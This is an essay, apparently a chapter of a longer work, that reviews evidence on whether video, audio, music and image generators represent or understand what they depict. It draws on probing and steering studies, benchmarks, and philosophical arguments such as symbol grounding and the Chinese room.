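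A language model rewrites the prompts before they reach Veo 3, and that model may have solved some of the tasks in words. Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably did so for the Sudoku puzzles. For the mazes, they checked that another of Google's language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably find the path from the picture alone. They did not measure physics in the same way because other benchmarks already covered it. Their examples of floating and falling objects therefore show that Veo 3 can depict these correctly, but not how reliably.

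### Recent tests

A generator can show the right outcome without simulating what leads to it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* gives the example of an apple that falls either because of the scene's physics or because the prompt mentioned the fall. *Motion Without State* (2026) provides some evidence on this from nine recent generators. In a series of tabletop scenes, the motion ended in the tray named in the prompt in every video the researchers could track, except those by Wan 2.2. But no generator got the order of the collisions along the way exactly right in more than one of six videos. The pace of events also depended on the length of the clip.

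*Motion Without State* concludes that a physical state carried from moment to moment is "largely absent" from these generators. Its explanation is that video diffusion models generate all the frames of a clip together. Such a model can set where the ball enters and where it ends up, then fill in the frames between. If so, the ball might spend longer behind the screen in a longer clip, even if it started at the same speed.

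*Principia* (2026) tests relations between two objects, such as which of two cylinders rolls faster. One generator's video correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling faster than a hollow one, but its video of a collision wrongly showed both blocks travelling the same distance. In other videos, the cylinders didn't roll at all or turned into different objects. These are individual examples, but they fit the conclusion of *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, that generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws.

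Some newer generators let a user act inside the video. An early one, Genie, learned from recordings of video games and inferred the players' actions from the video alone. Interaction makes better tests possible, since a user could stop the ball or push it at the last moment and see when it comes out. It only partly answers the objection that generators learn just by observing, because the network still learns from other people's actions. The survey treats it as an open question whether passive video is enough or a real world model requires interaction.

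### Videos that look right and break a law

A generator may have information about a physical law even if its videos break that law. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) ran a video diffusion model's generation process backwards on existing videos to find the corresponding activity inside the model. A probe could use this activity to distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones, even for laws that the model's own videos broke. But a property that a probe can read may have little influence on the output, as with the direction of the camera in PixArt-α. Detecting that something is wrong is also easier than working out what should happen instead.

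People also misjudge physics. Psychologists have found that many adults expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, when it actually goes straight. Few people could say offhand whether a solid or a hollow cylinder rolls down a slope faster. A video can therefore break a physical law without any viewer noticing, so looking right is poor evidence that its physics is right. But we take mistakes like the one about the tube as evidence that people's model of the world is rough and fails in unfamiliar cases, not that they have no model. By the same standard, a generator that sends the ball on a slightly wrong path could still have a simulator.

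But generators also make some errors that people hardly ever make. An adult may be wrong about when the ball will come out from behind the screen, but doesn't expect it to have vanished or become a cube. *LikePhys* (2025), which tests whether generators treat valid videos as more likely than impossible ones, found that they did best on optical effects. The generators differed most on whether things continue to exist and move consistently over time, especially over many frames or when something blocks the view. Losing track of objects is a failure to keep the map up to date, which is more basic than getting a physical law wrong. In one of the Physics-IQ events, a burning match goes into a glass of water. Runway Gen 3 continued the film with realistic frames in which a candle appeared from nowhere as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

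## Whether sound generators capture what is said and played

Generated speech can sound entirely natural without meaning anything. Pictures have no exact equivalent, because a picture in which nobody can recognise anything usually looks like a failure. The content of sound also varies more than that of pictures. A spoken sentence makes a statement, a recorded bark stands for a dog, and most music depicts nothing, so researchers have to look for different things in each.

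### Speech without words

WaveNet, a generator from Google DeepMind, builds a sound wave from at least 16,000 numbers per second and predicts each number from the ones before it. In *WaveNet* (2016), van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues trained it on 44 hours of speech from 109 English speakers. They gave the network the speaker's identity but not the words. The network produced invented words with realistic intonation and imitated the speakers' breathing and mouth movements.

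The network could use only about the last 300 milliseconds of sound, or two or three speech sounds. That is enough to learn which sounds can follow each other in English, but too little to keep track of a sentence. The babble therefore has much the same cause as the three-legged trousers from networks with narrow windows. When the researchers supplied linguistic information derived from a text, WaveNet read the text aloud, and listeners rated its English 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.55 for real recordings. The words came from the text, so fluent reading is not evidence that a network has learned anything about what it reads.

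Babble is the clearest case of pattern without meaning, but it poses a problem for the view that audiences supply the meaning of generated content. Listeners hear a voice but can't make out a statement, however willing they are to interpret it.

A network can learn real words from sound alone if the task is small enough. In *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018), Donahue, McAuley and Puckette trained a generator called WaveGAN on unlabeled recordings from a small vocabulary. It produced one-second clips containing intelligible words.

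### Separating the words from the voice

Google's AudioLM (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) generates longer stretches of speech using two kinds of token. One network, trained to fill in hidden stretches of recordings, supplies 25 content tokens per second from a vocabulary of 1,024. Another, which compresses and restores sound, supplies 600 acoustic tokens per second. AudioLM first predicts the content tokens for the whole clip, then the acoustic tokens to go with them. It learned from 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts.

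Borsos and colleagues call the content tokens "semantic", which is too strong a word. One test checked whether the tokens for a recording of "bit" were closer to those for another "bit" than to those for "bet". When the same speaker made all three recordings, the content tokens failed 6.7% of the time and the acoustic tokens 22.4%. This shows that the content tokens distinguish speech sounds well, but not that they carry the meanings of words.

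Two experiments show what each type of token contributes. In one, the researchers kept the content tokens of real recordings and generated new acoustic tokens, which preserved most of the words but changed the voice. A speech recogniser got 6.0% of the words wrong, compared with 2.5% for the original recordings, and a classifier identified the original speaker only 3.2% of the time. In the other, they trained a model on acoustic tokens alone and had it continue a four-second recording. The continuation kept the voice and the sound of the room, but the speech was often close to babble.

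"AudioLM: A Language Modeling Approach to Audio Generation" tests what the model learned about language by comparing the probabilities it gave to pairs of recordings. AudioLM gave a real word such as "brick" a higher probability than a non-word such as "blick" in 71.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It gave a grammatical sentence such as "the dogs sleep" a higher probability than "the dog sleep" in 64.7%. Two models trained on phonetic transcriptions scored 63.7% and 66.8% on grammar, so AudioLM did about as well from sound alone, though it was far behind them on words.

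Listeners also heard three seconds of real speech, followed by seven seconds that were either real or generated. They correctly identified which it was in 51.2% of 1,000 judgements, which is no better than chance. They would presumably have recognised a continuation full of nonsense as generated. But seven seconds is only a sentence or two, and someone listening for an artificial voice may overlook a pointless remark. Borsos and colleagues didn't separately ask whether the continuations made sense, so their evidence about sense is much weaker than their evidence about words and grammar.

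Some later speech models start from a language model already trained on text. *AudioPaLM* (2023) describes one, SpeechLM, whose developers replaced the text tokens with speech tokens and continued training the model on speech. The model can therefore use some of what it learned from text, which makes it a poor guide to what a network can learn from sound alone.

### A dog barks, then a door slams

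For sound effects, a test similar to the horse and the astronaut uses a pair of prompts such as "a dog barks, then a door slams" and "a door slams, then a dog barks". A generator that only matched keywords would produce both sounds but ignore their order. Neither order is much more common in life, so a generator that gets the order wrong can't be falling back on the usual scene, as it could with the horse and the astronaut. But a generator that ignores the order will still be right about half the time.

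The usual measures for generated sound are bad at detecting when sounds occur in the wrong order. Many studies use CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP that scores how well a recording matches a description. *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language* (2023) tested two models that search for recordings by description. When the researchers swapped the order of events in the descriptions, one model found the original recordings just as often as before, while the other's success rate fell by 27 points. Even *ELSA* (2026), a newer measure that compares individual sounds with the text, does not explicitly model their order.

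In *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured order by asking seven generators for sequences of two, three or four sounds. A language model that takes in audio checked whether every sound was present and, if so, whether the order was right. On 150 clips, its judgments matched those of human judges about 90% of the time on which sounds were present and 93.5% of the time on order.

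When both sounds were present, AudioLDM2 had them in the right order 55.7% of the time and Stable Audio Open 57.6%, hardly better than chance. Tango2 reached 68.6% and EzAudio 72.0%. The three versions of a newer model, TangoFlux, scored between 92.4% and 96.1%, so the requested order clearly affected their output. The next table gives the percentage of clips with every sound present and in order. For the last row, the researchers joined real recordings in a known order and gave them to the same judge.

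| Source of the sound | Two sounds | Three sounds | Four sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Tango2 | 46.0 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| TangoFlux, basic version | 72.0 | 32.8 | 7.6 |
| TangoFlux, after training on the judge's feedback | 85.5 | 55.0 | 18.4 |
| Real recordings | 89.1 | 77.5 | 57.6 |

The last row matters because the judge makes mistakes, especially with four sounds. Compared with that row, the best generator is close to the limit for two sounds and far below it for four. Much of the shortfall comes from missing sounds. With four sounds, the best version of TangoFlux produced all of them in 41.3% of clips, and 44.6% of those complete clips had the right order. On prompts written as short stories, such as rain, then a passing car, then thunder, it succeeded 49.9% of the time.

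Feedback improved TangoFlux much as rewarding correct arrangements improved image generators. Kuan and colleagues had the basic TangoFlux produce several clips for each prompt, then trained it to favour those that a smaller version of the judge accepted. Because the two judges are closely related, the final scores may be somewhat too high.

The example prompts that Kuan and colleagues give mention the sounds in the order in which they should occur, so a generator could also pass by following the order of mention, which is easier than understanding the word "then". "A door slams after a dog barks" would be a better test, because the door is mentioned first but should be heard second.

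Some systems use a language model to put the sounds in order. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-Gen-Preview Technical Report* (2026) mentions the earlier Make-An-Audio 2, in which a language model turns the description into a structured sequence of events. The report's own system is meant to generate whole scenes, where dialogue, background noise and effects have to fit together. If the sounds in such a scene come out in the right order, the sound generator may have contributed little to that, as with image products that have a planning stage.

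There is much less evidence about other relations between sounds than about relations in pictures. *Rel2Traj* (2026), a method for placing sounds in the space around a listener, reports that earlier methods gave each source its own direction but didn't specify how the sources should move relative to one another. It adds these relations as explicit geometric constraints. Kuan and colleagues judged only finished clips, so their results don't show how a generator turns "then" into a position in time, whereas experiments with coloured shapes have shown how one turns "above" into a position in space.

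### Tonic, dominant and expectation

A few pieces of music imitate cuckoos or thunderstorms, but most aren't about anything the way a picture of a horse is. Listeners still have a lot to follow in them. Much Western music has a key, which consists of a central note and the scale built on it. The chord on the central note, the tonic, sounds stable, while the chord on the fifth note, the dominant, sounds tense, as if the tonic should follow. In C major, these are the chords of C and G. A phrase that moves from G to C sounds finished, while one that stops on G sounds incomplete. A composer can also surprise listeners by following the G with A minor, which musicians call a deceptive cadence.

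Understanding a chord in this sense means hearing its function, which is its place in the key and what is likely to follow. *From Human Narrative to Harmonic Structure* (2026) cites research that describes these expectations in terms of probability and surprise and finds that they matter to how people hear music. This gives music generators an advantage over image generators, because a model that predicts the next note is trained on a task very close to what a listener does when expecting a chord.

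But a generator can produce a plausible G followed by C without representing keys, for instance by copying common sequences. Researchers have used probes to look for representations of keys, as they have for depth in pictures.

### What probes find in Jukebox and MusicGen

OpenAI's Jukebox generates songs as audio tokens. According to *Jukebox* (2020), an early version could stay musically coherent for more than a minute. In *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval* (2021), Castellon, Donahue and Liang played recordings to the finished model and trained probes on the activity of its middle layer. The probes scored 66.7 out of 100 at identifying the key of electronic dance tracks. Probes on three other networks, which had learned to label music or to recognise when excerpts came from the same recording, scored between 12.8 and 14.9.

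Jukebox had far more information about key than networks trained for other purposes. But chroma, a simple measurement of how strongly each of the twelve notes sounds, scored 56.5 with no training on music beyond the probe's. So most of the information the probe needed was fairly easy to get from the sound.

Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) ran into the same difficulty in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* They made short synthetic clips that each isolate one property, such as a chord type played on 92 different instruments, so that a probe couldn't rely on musical style. They tested Jukebox and MusicGen, an open generator that makes music from text. Averaged over seven properties, the probes scored 0.984 for Jukebox and between 0.914 and 0.950 for three sizes of MusicGen, where 1 is perfect. Probes using a combination of standard sound measurements scored 0.936, within MusicGen's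 range.

The models beat the measurements more clearly on sequences of four chords, where Jukebox scored 0.971, the large MusicGen 0.901 and the measurements 0.868. For single notes, the large MusicGen did worse than the measurements. Wei and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder tests. Their results are weaker evidence than the probes of depth in Stable Diffusion, which had a much clearer lead.

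### Changing the music from the inside

Changing a generator's internal activity shows whether it uses the information a probe can read there. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity in MusicGen that correspond to properties such as a note or a scale. They added these patterns as the model generated music, then used probes to check whether the music had the property. The table compares how well the probes could detect each property in test clips with how often the edited music had it.

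| Property | Read from the activity | Guessing | Weakest edit | Strongest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.850 | 0.083 | 0.231 | 0.824 |
| Chord type | 0.984 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.344 |
| Scale | 0.956 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| Chord progression | 0.943 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.114 |

The edits worked well for single notes. They hardly worked for scales and progressions, even though the probes could detect them, and the same was true of the camera's direction in PixArt-α. Part of the explanation may be that Zhao and colleagues added the same pattern throughout the piece, which suits a single note but not a progression, whose chords change over time. The probes had also been trained on simple synthetic clips, so they may have been inaccurate on fuller music.

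*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) used extra networks to break MusicGen's activity into features, without starting from a list of concepts. Some features matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos, while others had no established name, such as a single instrument holding a single note. Strengthening a feature brought the music closer to the feature's typical examples in 15% to 35% of cases, depending on the layer and settings. In a listening test with 50 of the features that worked best, people matched the edited clip to the right example 66% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

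Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, studied how words in a prompt affect three diffusion models for music. For example, they gave one layer a prompt with a male voice and all the other layers the same prompt with a female voice. The same few neighbouring layers had most of the influence over voice, tempo, mood, instruments and genre. In Ace-Step, these were two of the 24 layers. This shows where the words take effect, but most of these concepts concern the overall sound of a piece, not how one chord leads to the next.

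### How a cadence ends

The best evidence about chord function comes from models that write notation instead of sound. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) studies Aria, which represents music as a list of notes with their pitch, start and length. The researchers cut off Bach chorales just after a dominant chord and let Aria continue. In major-key chorales, it went to the tonic 87.5% of the time.

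The researchers then lowered one note of the dominant chord by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano. In C major, this turns the B in the G chord into a B flat. The B lies just below the tonic, C, and creates much of the pull towards it. After this change, Aria went to the tonic only 51.4% of the time. So Aria's continuation depends on the note that music theorists consider important.

Probes distinguished major from minor 82.1% of the time and identified the key 65.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing the key. They often confused C major with A minor, but less often with C minor. Silberschein and colleagues point out that this matches music theory, in which C major and A minor are closely related. However, the two keys share all their notes, so a probe that only counted notes would confuse them too.

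The interventions are more convincing. Without them, 81% of Aria's continuations went to the original tonic. When the researchers pushed Aria's activity from a major key towards the minor key with the same central note, 57% went to the minor tonic. When they pushed it towards the relative minor, as from C major to A minor, the share that went to that key's tonic rose to 32%. Aria evidently uses a representation of key to determine the next chord, at least in Bach chorales, which follow unusually strict conventions.

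Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, searched two models that write music as text, ChatMusician and MuPT, for the connections behind the step from dominant to tonic. The models received 963 excerpts from folk tunes, with the chords written as letters, and had to name the final chord. Removing the most important connections, under 6% of the total, turned 83% of ChatMusician's correct answers and 88% of MuPT's into wrong ones. Removing the same number of random connections made little difference.

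In four-part chorales, connections from the bass line mattered less than random ones, although a human analyst would pay particular attention to the bass. This is probably because the text already names each chord, so the model doesn't need to infer it from the notes. The use of text also limits what the study shows about hearing, because a model can learn that the letter A tends to follow E in A major much as it learns spelling. For generators that produce actual sound, none of these studies has shown comparable control over how a cadence ends.

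### Expression and the listener

A sceptic can accept all of this and object that keys and chords are not what people value in music. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, in *What Is Art?*, held that an artist passes on feelings he has lived through. Others locate musical expression in the listener's response. Either way, the argument about a generated lament runs roughly as follows:

1. Music expresses sadness only because a composer or performer puts it there, or because listeners respond with it.
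2. A generator has no sadness to put there.
3. So any sadness in its music comes from the listeners.

The usual reply is that listeners respond to structure in the music itself. The music theorist Leonard Meyer argued in *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956) that music moves people largely by raising expectations and then delaying or denying them. If so, a deceptive cadence affects listeners because of its chords, whether or not anyone intended it. A wind chime that happened to play a dominant and then a tonic would really have played them, whereas marks left by the sea on a beach may not be words even if they look like words. A chord doesn't have to refer to anything, so a maker without intentions is less of a problem for music than for speech.

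Castellon and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They trained probes on Jukebox's activity to predict the emotional responses people had reported to 744 clips. The probes accounted for 72% of the variation in how intense the responses were and 62% in how positive they were. Since the probes' only information came from the sound, listeners can't simply be making up the responses. But the clips were existing recordings rather than music Jukebox generated, and the performers may well have intended the feelings that people reported.

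The sceptic can also point out, correctly, that a dominant chord is tense only to people who have learned to expect the tonic. The tension is therefore a relation between the sound and an experienced listener. But people who know the style expect the same chord, and Aria, which learned from notes alone, usually continues with it too. On Tolstoy's view, Aria would still lack what matters, because it has never felt relief at hearing that chord.

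## Whether representing a thing amounts to understanding it

Some patterns of activity inside Stable Diffusion track where objects are and how far away they are, and the network uses at least some of these patterns to generate images. Someone can accept this and still doubt that the network understands horses. The pattern associated with horses may represent only certain arrangements of pixels. Even if it represents horses, having it may fall far short of understanding them, just as a thermometer can register the temperature correctly without understanding heat.

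### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the first of these difficulties in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads her to more Chinese words, so she will never learn that any of them refers to horses. Grounding is whatever connects words to the things they refer to. Harnad was writing about the AI programs of his time, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules.

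Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders, without knowing what "coconut" refers to. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the islanders might never notice the octopus, but its messages still seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

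An image generator is in a better position than the octopus because it trains on photographs as well as words. An octopus that also received photographs could connect "coconut" with a round brown shape, though it would learn little about how heavy coconuts are. Harnad's own solution was also to connect symbols to sensory representations that let a system recognise things and tell them apart.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one representation to another. If the network links its state for the word "horse" to its state for the look of a horse, something still has to make the second state about horses. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict millions of such recordings. The network would link "horse" to sights, sounds and movements in great detail, but it would still have learned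 only from recordings.

### Causes, functions and relations

One possible answer is causal contact. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. A state in an image generator carries information about horses through a longer causal chain, from the horse to the photograph, the caption and the training. The length of the chain needn't matter, since most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that CLIP, the network behind some text encoders, has an indirect causal connection to the world.

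But causal contact can't be the whole answer, because it doesn't explain error. Suppose a state becomes active for horses and sometimes for cows in poor light. Both cause it, so causation alone doesn't determine whether it represents horses and is wrong about the cows, or represents "horse or badly lit cow" and is always right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In a generative model, the same state could represent horses, pictures of horses, or any pixels that look like horses.

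One way to decide what a state represents is to look at its function. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that fly past, so an experimenter can fool it with a pellet. On this view, the state that triggers the tongue is about flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies and survive. Responding to a pellet is an error because pellets would not have fed them.

Training also selects states in a network, since it keeps whatever lowers the error. A state for horses survives because it helps predict the noise in pictures of horses. But a perfectly faked photograph of a horse would help it survive just as well as a real one, whereas a frog gets no food from a pellet. This suggests that the state's function concerns how pictures look, and only indirectly horses themselves.

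Coelho Mollo and Millière reach much the same conclusion. They think CLIP and DALL·E 2 are unlikely to refer to the world, because nothing in their training gives their internal states a function that depends on how the world is. In a later blog post, they write that without the right learning history, a model that takes in images may represent only "patterns in pixel space". They think chatbots are more likely to refer to the world, even those trained only on text, because engineers train them further to give accurate answers. Under that training, a false statement about Paris counts as an error because it doesn't match the actual city.

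It is odd to conclude that a network could refer to Paris after reading about it but not after training on thousands of photographs of it. Further training may narrow this difference. Rewarding a generator for putting the dog to the left of the cat probably doesn't, because the picture only has to match the prompt, even if the prompt asks for a winged purple horse. Vision Banana, the version of Google's generator that learned to report distances, is a stronger example. When it misjudged the distance to a spot at a temple in Kyoto, it was wrong about a real place. Its training examples for distance came from rendering software, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an agent can refer to objects in a virtual world where it has learned to act.

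They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in a closed domain such as Othello, where keeping track of the board is the best way to predict legal moves. The same argument could apply to depth in Stable Diffusion, since tracking distance helps predict pixels, but a painted backdrop can produce the same pixels as a real street.

The remaining answer is that a state gets its content from its relations to other states. For example, "left" is the opposite of "right", and red is closer to orange than to green. Such relations may be enough for words such as "and", but they don't seem enough for "left". Suppose engineers mirrored every training photograph and kept the captions as they were. The generator's states for "left" and "right" could still be related in the same way, but "left" would now go with the right-hand side of the photograph. Causes or functions are therefore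 also needed to determine what the states represent.

The published version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), therefore requires both a causal connection to the world and a history of selection for carrying information about it. One reader of the blog post objected that engineers also choose the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour, and that a human judges the success in both cases. A defender can accept that the controller represents temperature in a minimal way, since Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that representation requires a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks instead whether language models could be just as successful without referring to the world. If they could, their success would not be evidence that they do refer to it.

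Harnad rejected the paper's conclusion in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog, Skywritings. He agrees that people learn most words from other words, but he estimates that a person needs about 1,000 words whose meaning comes from directly recognising and handling things. Definitions can then supply the rest of the dictionary. Vision Banana meets part of this standard because it can identify a skateboard in a photograph, but it can't handle one. Harnad would take more seriously a robot that learned by handling things. Coelho Mollo and Millière would too, but for a different reason. They write that training keeps some internal states in recent robot-control models because those states help the robot act successfully.

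### Whether image and text models arrange concepts alike

If the world shapes what networks learn, networks that learn from different kinds of data might come to organise it in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of model considered the same items similar. Their measure was

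alignment = average over all items of (shared neighbours / k)

For each item, they found the k pictures closest to it in the vision model and the k captions closest to it in the language model, then counted the items that appeared on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists for a picture of a horse share three items, that picture scores 0.3. With 1,000 items, two unrelated models would average about 0.01.

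The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions tended to match the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Similarly, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, partly because fewer representations can serve many tasks than a few. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared people to prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also found that what vision and language models share reflects fine distinctions that people make.

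Later studies suggest that the convergence is more limited. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the depth and width of networks can distort measures of similarity. The trend still holds for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), as reported in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is more sceptical and argues that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as networks grow.

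In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace this to the data, so they don't expect larger models to fix it. Vision-language models built on better-matched parts made fewer mistakes. Earlier work had found that a simple linear connection is often enough for a language model to caption pictures. Both results can hold if a rough match is enough to mention a horse and rider in a caption but not to answer harder questions. Huh and colleagues themselves warn that different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can reveal a thing's shape but not its colour.

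Even a perfect match between language and vision models would not fully solve the grounding problem. The philosopher Anders Søgaard proposed that matching a language model's words to a vision model's objects could help solve it. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) disputes this. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some mapping between two sets of things is always easy to find. This is less of a problem for Huh and colleagues' measure, which fixes in advance which caption belongs to which picture. But both models learned from material that people produced, so their agreement about horses, for example, may reflect what horses are like or how people photograph and describe them.

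*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of data lead to similar structure but rejects the reference to Plato. It argues that reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This objection affects the wording more than the measurements, since networks could still converge on the same model of reality.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) denies that any program could be sufficient for understanding, however well its symbols match the world. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People pass in a story and questions about it, also in Chinese. In the story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle follows the rules and produces the same answer as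 a native speaker. But he understands none of the Chinese and doesn't know that the symbols are about hamburgers.

For an image generator, the argument would run like this:

1. A man in the room receives prompts in Chinese and does by hand all the arithmetic that the generator does.
2. He passes out a grid of numbers, which a printer outside turns into a picture of an astronaut on a horse.
3. He doesn't understand the prompt and doesn't know that he has drawn a horse.
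4. So running the program isn't enough for understanding.

If the man saw the print, he would recognise the horse at once, whereas he could look at the Chinese answers for years without learning what they mean. But he would be using his own eyes and knowledge of horses, so his recognising it doesn't show that the program understands the picture.

Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer in a robot that moves around and perceives things. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle replied by imagining his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but to him they are only more symbols to process. This shows that he doesn't learn where the symbols come from, not that they lack the connection to the world that the critics proposed. On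 Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state can refer to something even if no part of the system knows that it does.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the calculations in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

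Searle's answer assumes that a person must understand whatever happens inside them. The systems reply denies this. People digest food and keep their balance without knowing how, and a defender can say that the memorised program is a second system in the same head. Searle calls this implausible, since one system would know that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and the other only which squiggle follows which. He is right that his critics can't simply assume that the second system understands, but his own case rests mainly on what the man would notice. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about that for a real generator, because a single picture would take him many thousands of years at one multiplication per second.

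Searle held that a nonliving machine could understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but that running the right program would not be enough. He didn't say which powers these are, so probes and interventions can't count for or against his view. They reveal what a network computes, and he already granted that a machine could perform the right computation.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

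Understanding can also be judged by what it enables someone to do. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Mitchell (2023) describes the mental models people use to predict the results of actions, plan in unfamiliar situations, imagine what would have happened otherwise, and explain their own decisions. She gives the example of a Tesla that kept braking at the same place for no obvious reason. Its owner found a billboard there showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car had recognised the sign but not that it was part of an advertisement.

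Mitchell applies the same standard to the Othello network. She accepts that it uses an internal board, but says a humanlike model of Othello would also encode the rules, support reasoning about strategy, adapt to new versions of the game and help the network explain its moves. On this view, representing something is part of understanding it, and a system can have the other parts to varying degrees.

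By that standard, a plain image generator does poorly but doesn't fail completely. With a little further training, it can recognise objects and estimate distances. Video generators can predict some events but often fail in situations unlike those in their training data. Stable Diffusion can't explain why it put the rider on top of the horse. It can respond to "what if" questions in a limited way, since changing the prompt to "a horse with a broken leg" changes the picture, but a vet could also say what would happen to the horse.

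People usually understand at least as much as they can make. Someone who can draw a chess position can normally say which piece is the king. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, proposed that generative models, unlike people, can produce things without a matching ability to interpret them. Its experiments with text and pictures supported the hypothesis, though the results varied by task. In 2023, however, most image generators couldn't answer questions about a picture, so comparing the two abilities for pictures usually meant pairing a generator with a separate interpreting model. A gap could simply mean that the interpreter was the worse model.

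Newer systems that produce both text and images allow a fairer test. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) presents GapEval, a benchmark in which a model can answer each question either in words or with an image. Nine such systems of various designs showed a persistent gap between their answers in words and their answers in images. The paper concludes that these systems' unification of understanding and generation is only "surface-level".

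Part of the explanation may be how engineers build these models. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), interpreting a picture depends mostly on its general content, while producing one requires fine detail, and many systems therefore process pictures differently for each task. Learning to generate pictures has so far done little to improve how these systems interpret them. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) tests more than 30 models, comparing their direct answers with those they give after generating an image. Models built from the same base model behaved much alike, and those that shared only a similar design did so less, which suggests that a model's answers depend heavily on its base model.

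Whether image generators do better than models that answer in words depends on the task. They did better at working out where a missing shadow falls, but much worse at scenes that require arithmetic unless a language model helped. So a single score for "understanding" would hide much of what these systems can and can't do.

### The parts of a bicycle that roll on the ground

In *Form, function, and the giant gulf* (2022), Marcus wanted a test with a clear right answer, which impossible scenes can't provide because nobody can say what they should look like. After a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, he asked image generators for everyday things whose parts have obvious functions. One prompt was "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". Another asked for a white bike with the parts that you push with your feet in orange. Craiyon, a small free generator,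 did badly, and Stable Diffusion did little better. Stable Diffusion had trouble even with a white bicycle with green wheels, which requires no knowledge of what wheels do.

In November 2024, Marcus (2024) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis repeated such tests on ChatGPT, which then used DALL·E 3 to draw. If a picture was wrong, they explained the problem and let it try again, up to three attempts per task. It got two of the 17 tasks right on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the third, and failed the other 13.

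ChatGPT drew a bicycle with the labels for the front and rear wheels in the wrong places, and its next two attempts didn't fix this. When asked for a rabbit with four ears, it drew one with two, though the accompanying text said the rabbit had four. When asked for a violin without a bridge, it included the bridge every time. Marcus and Davis note that ChatGPT's text reflected the request correctly for the rabbit and the violin, but the pictures didn't. Much of the failure therefore lay between the language model and the image generator. They also warn against describing such errors in terms suited to human errors, especially from a few examples.

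If a system draws a bicycle that looks right but labels its parts wrongly, that is strong evidence that it hasn't connected the look of a wheel to its function. It is weaker evidence that the system doesn't know what a wheel looks like or where it goes, since the drawing may get both right. People often show the reverse pattern. Many who ride a bicycle every day draw a poor one from memory, sometimes with the chain around both wheels, yet they know which parts touch the road.

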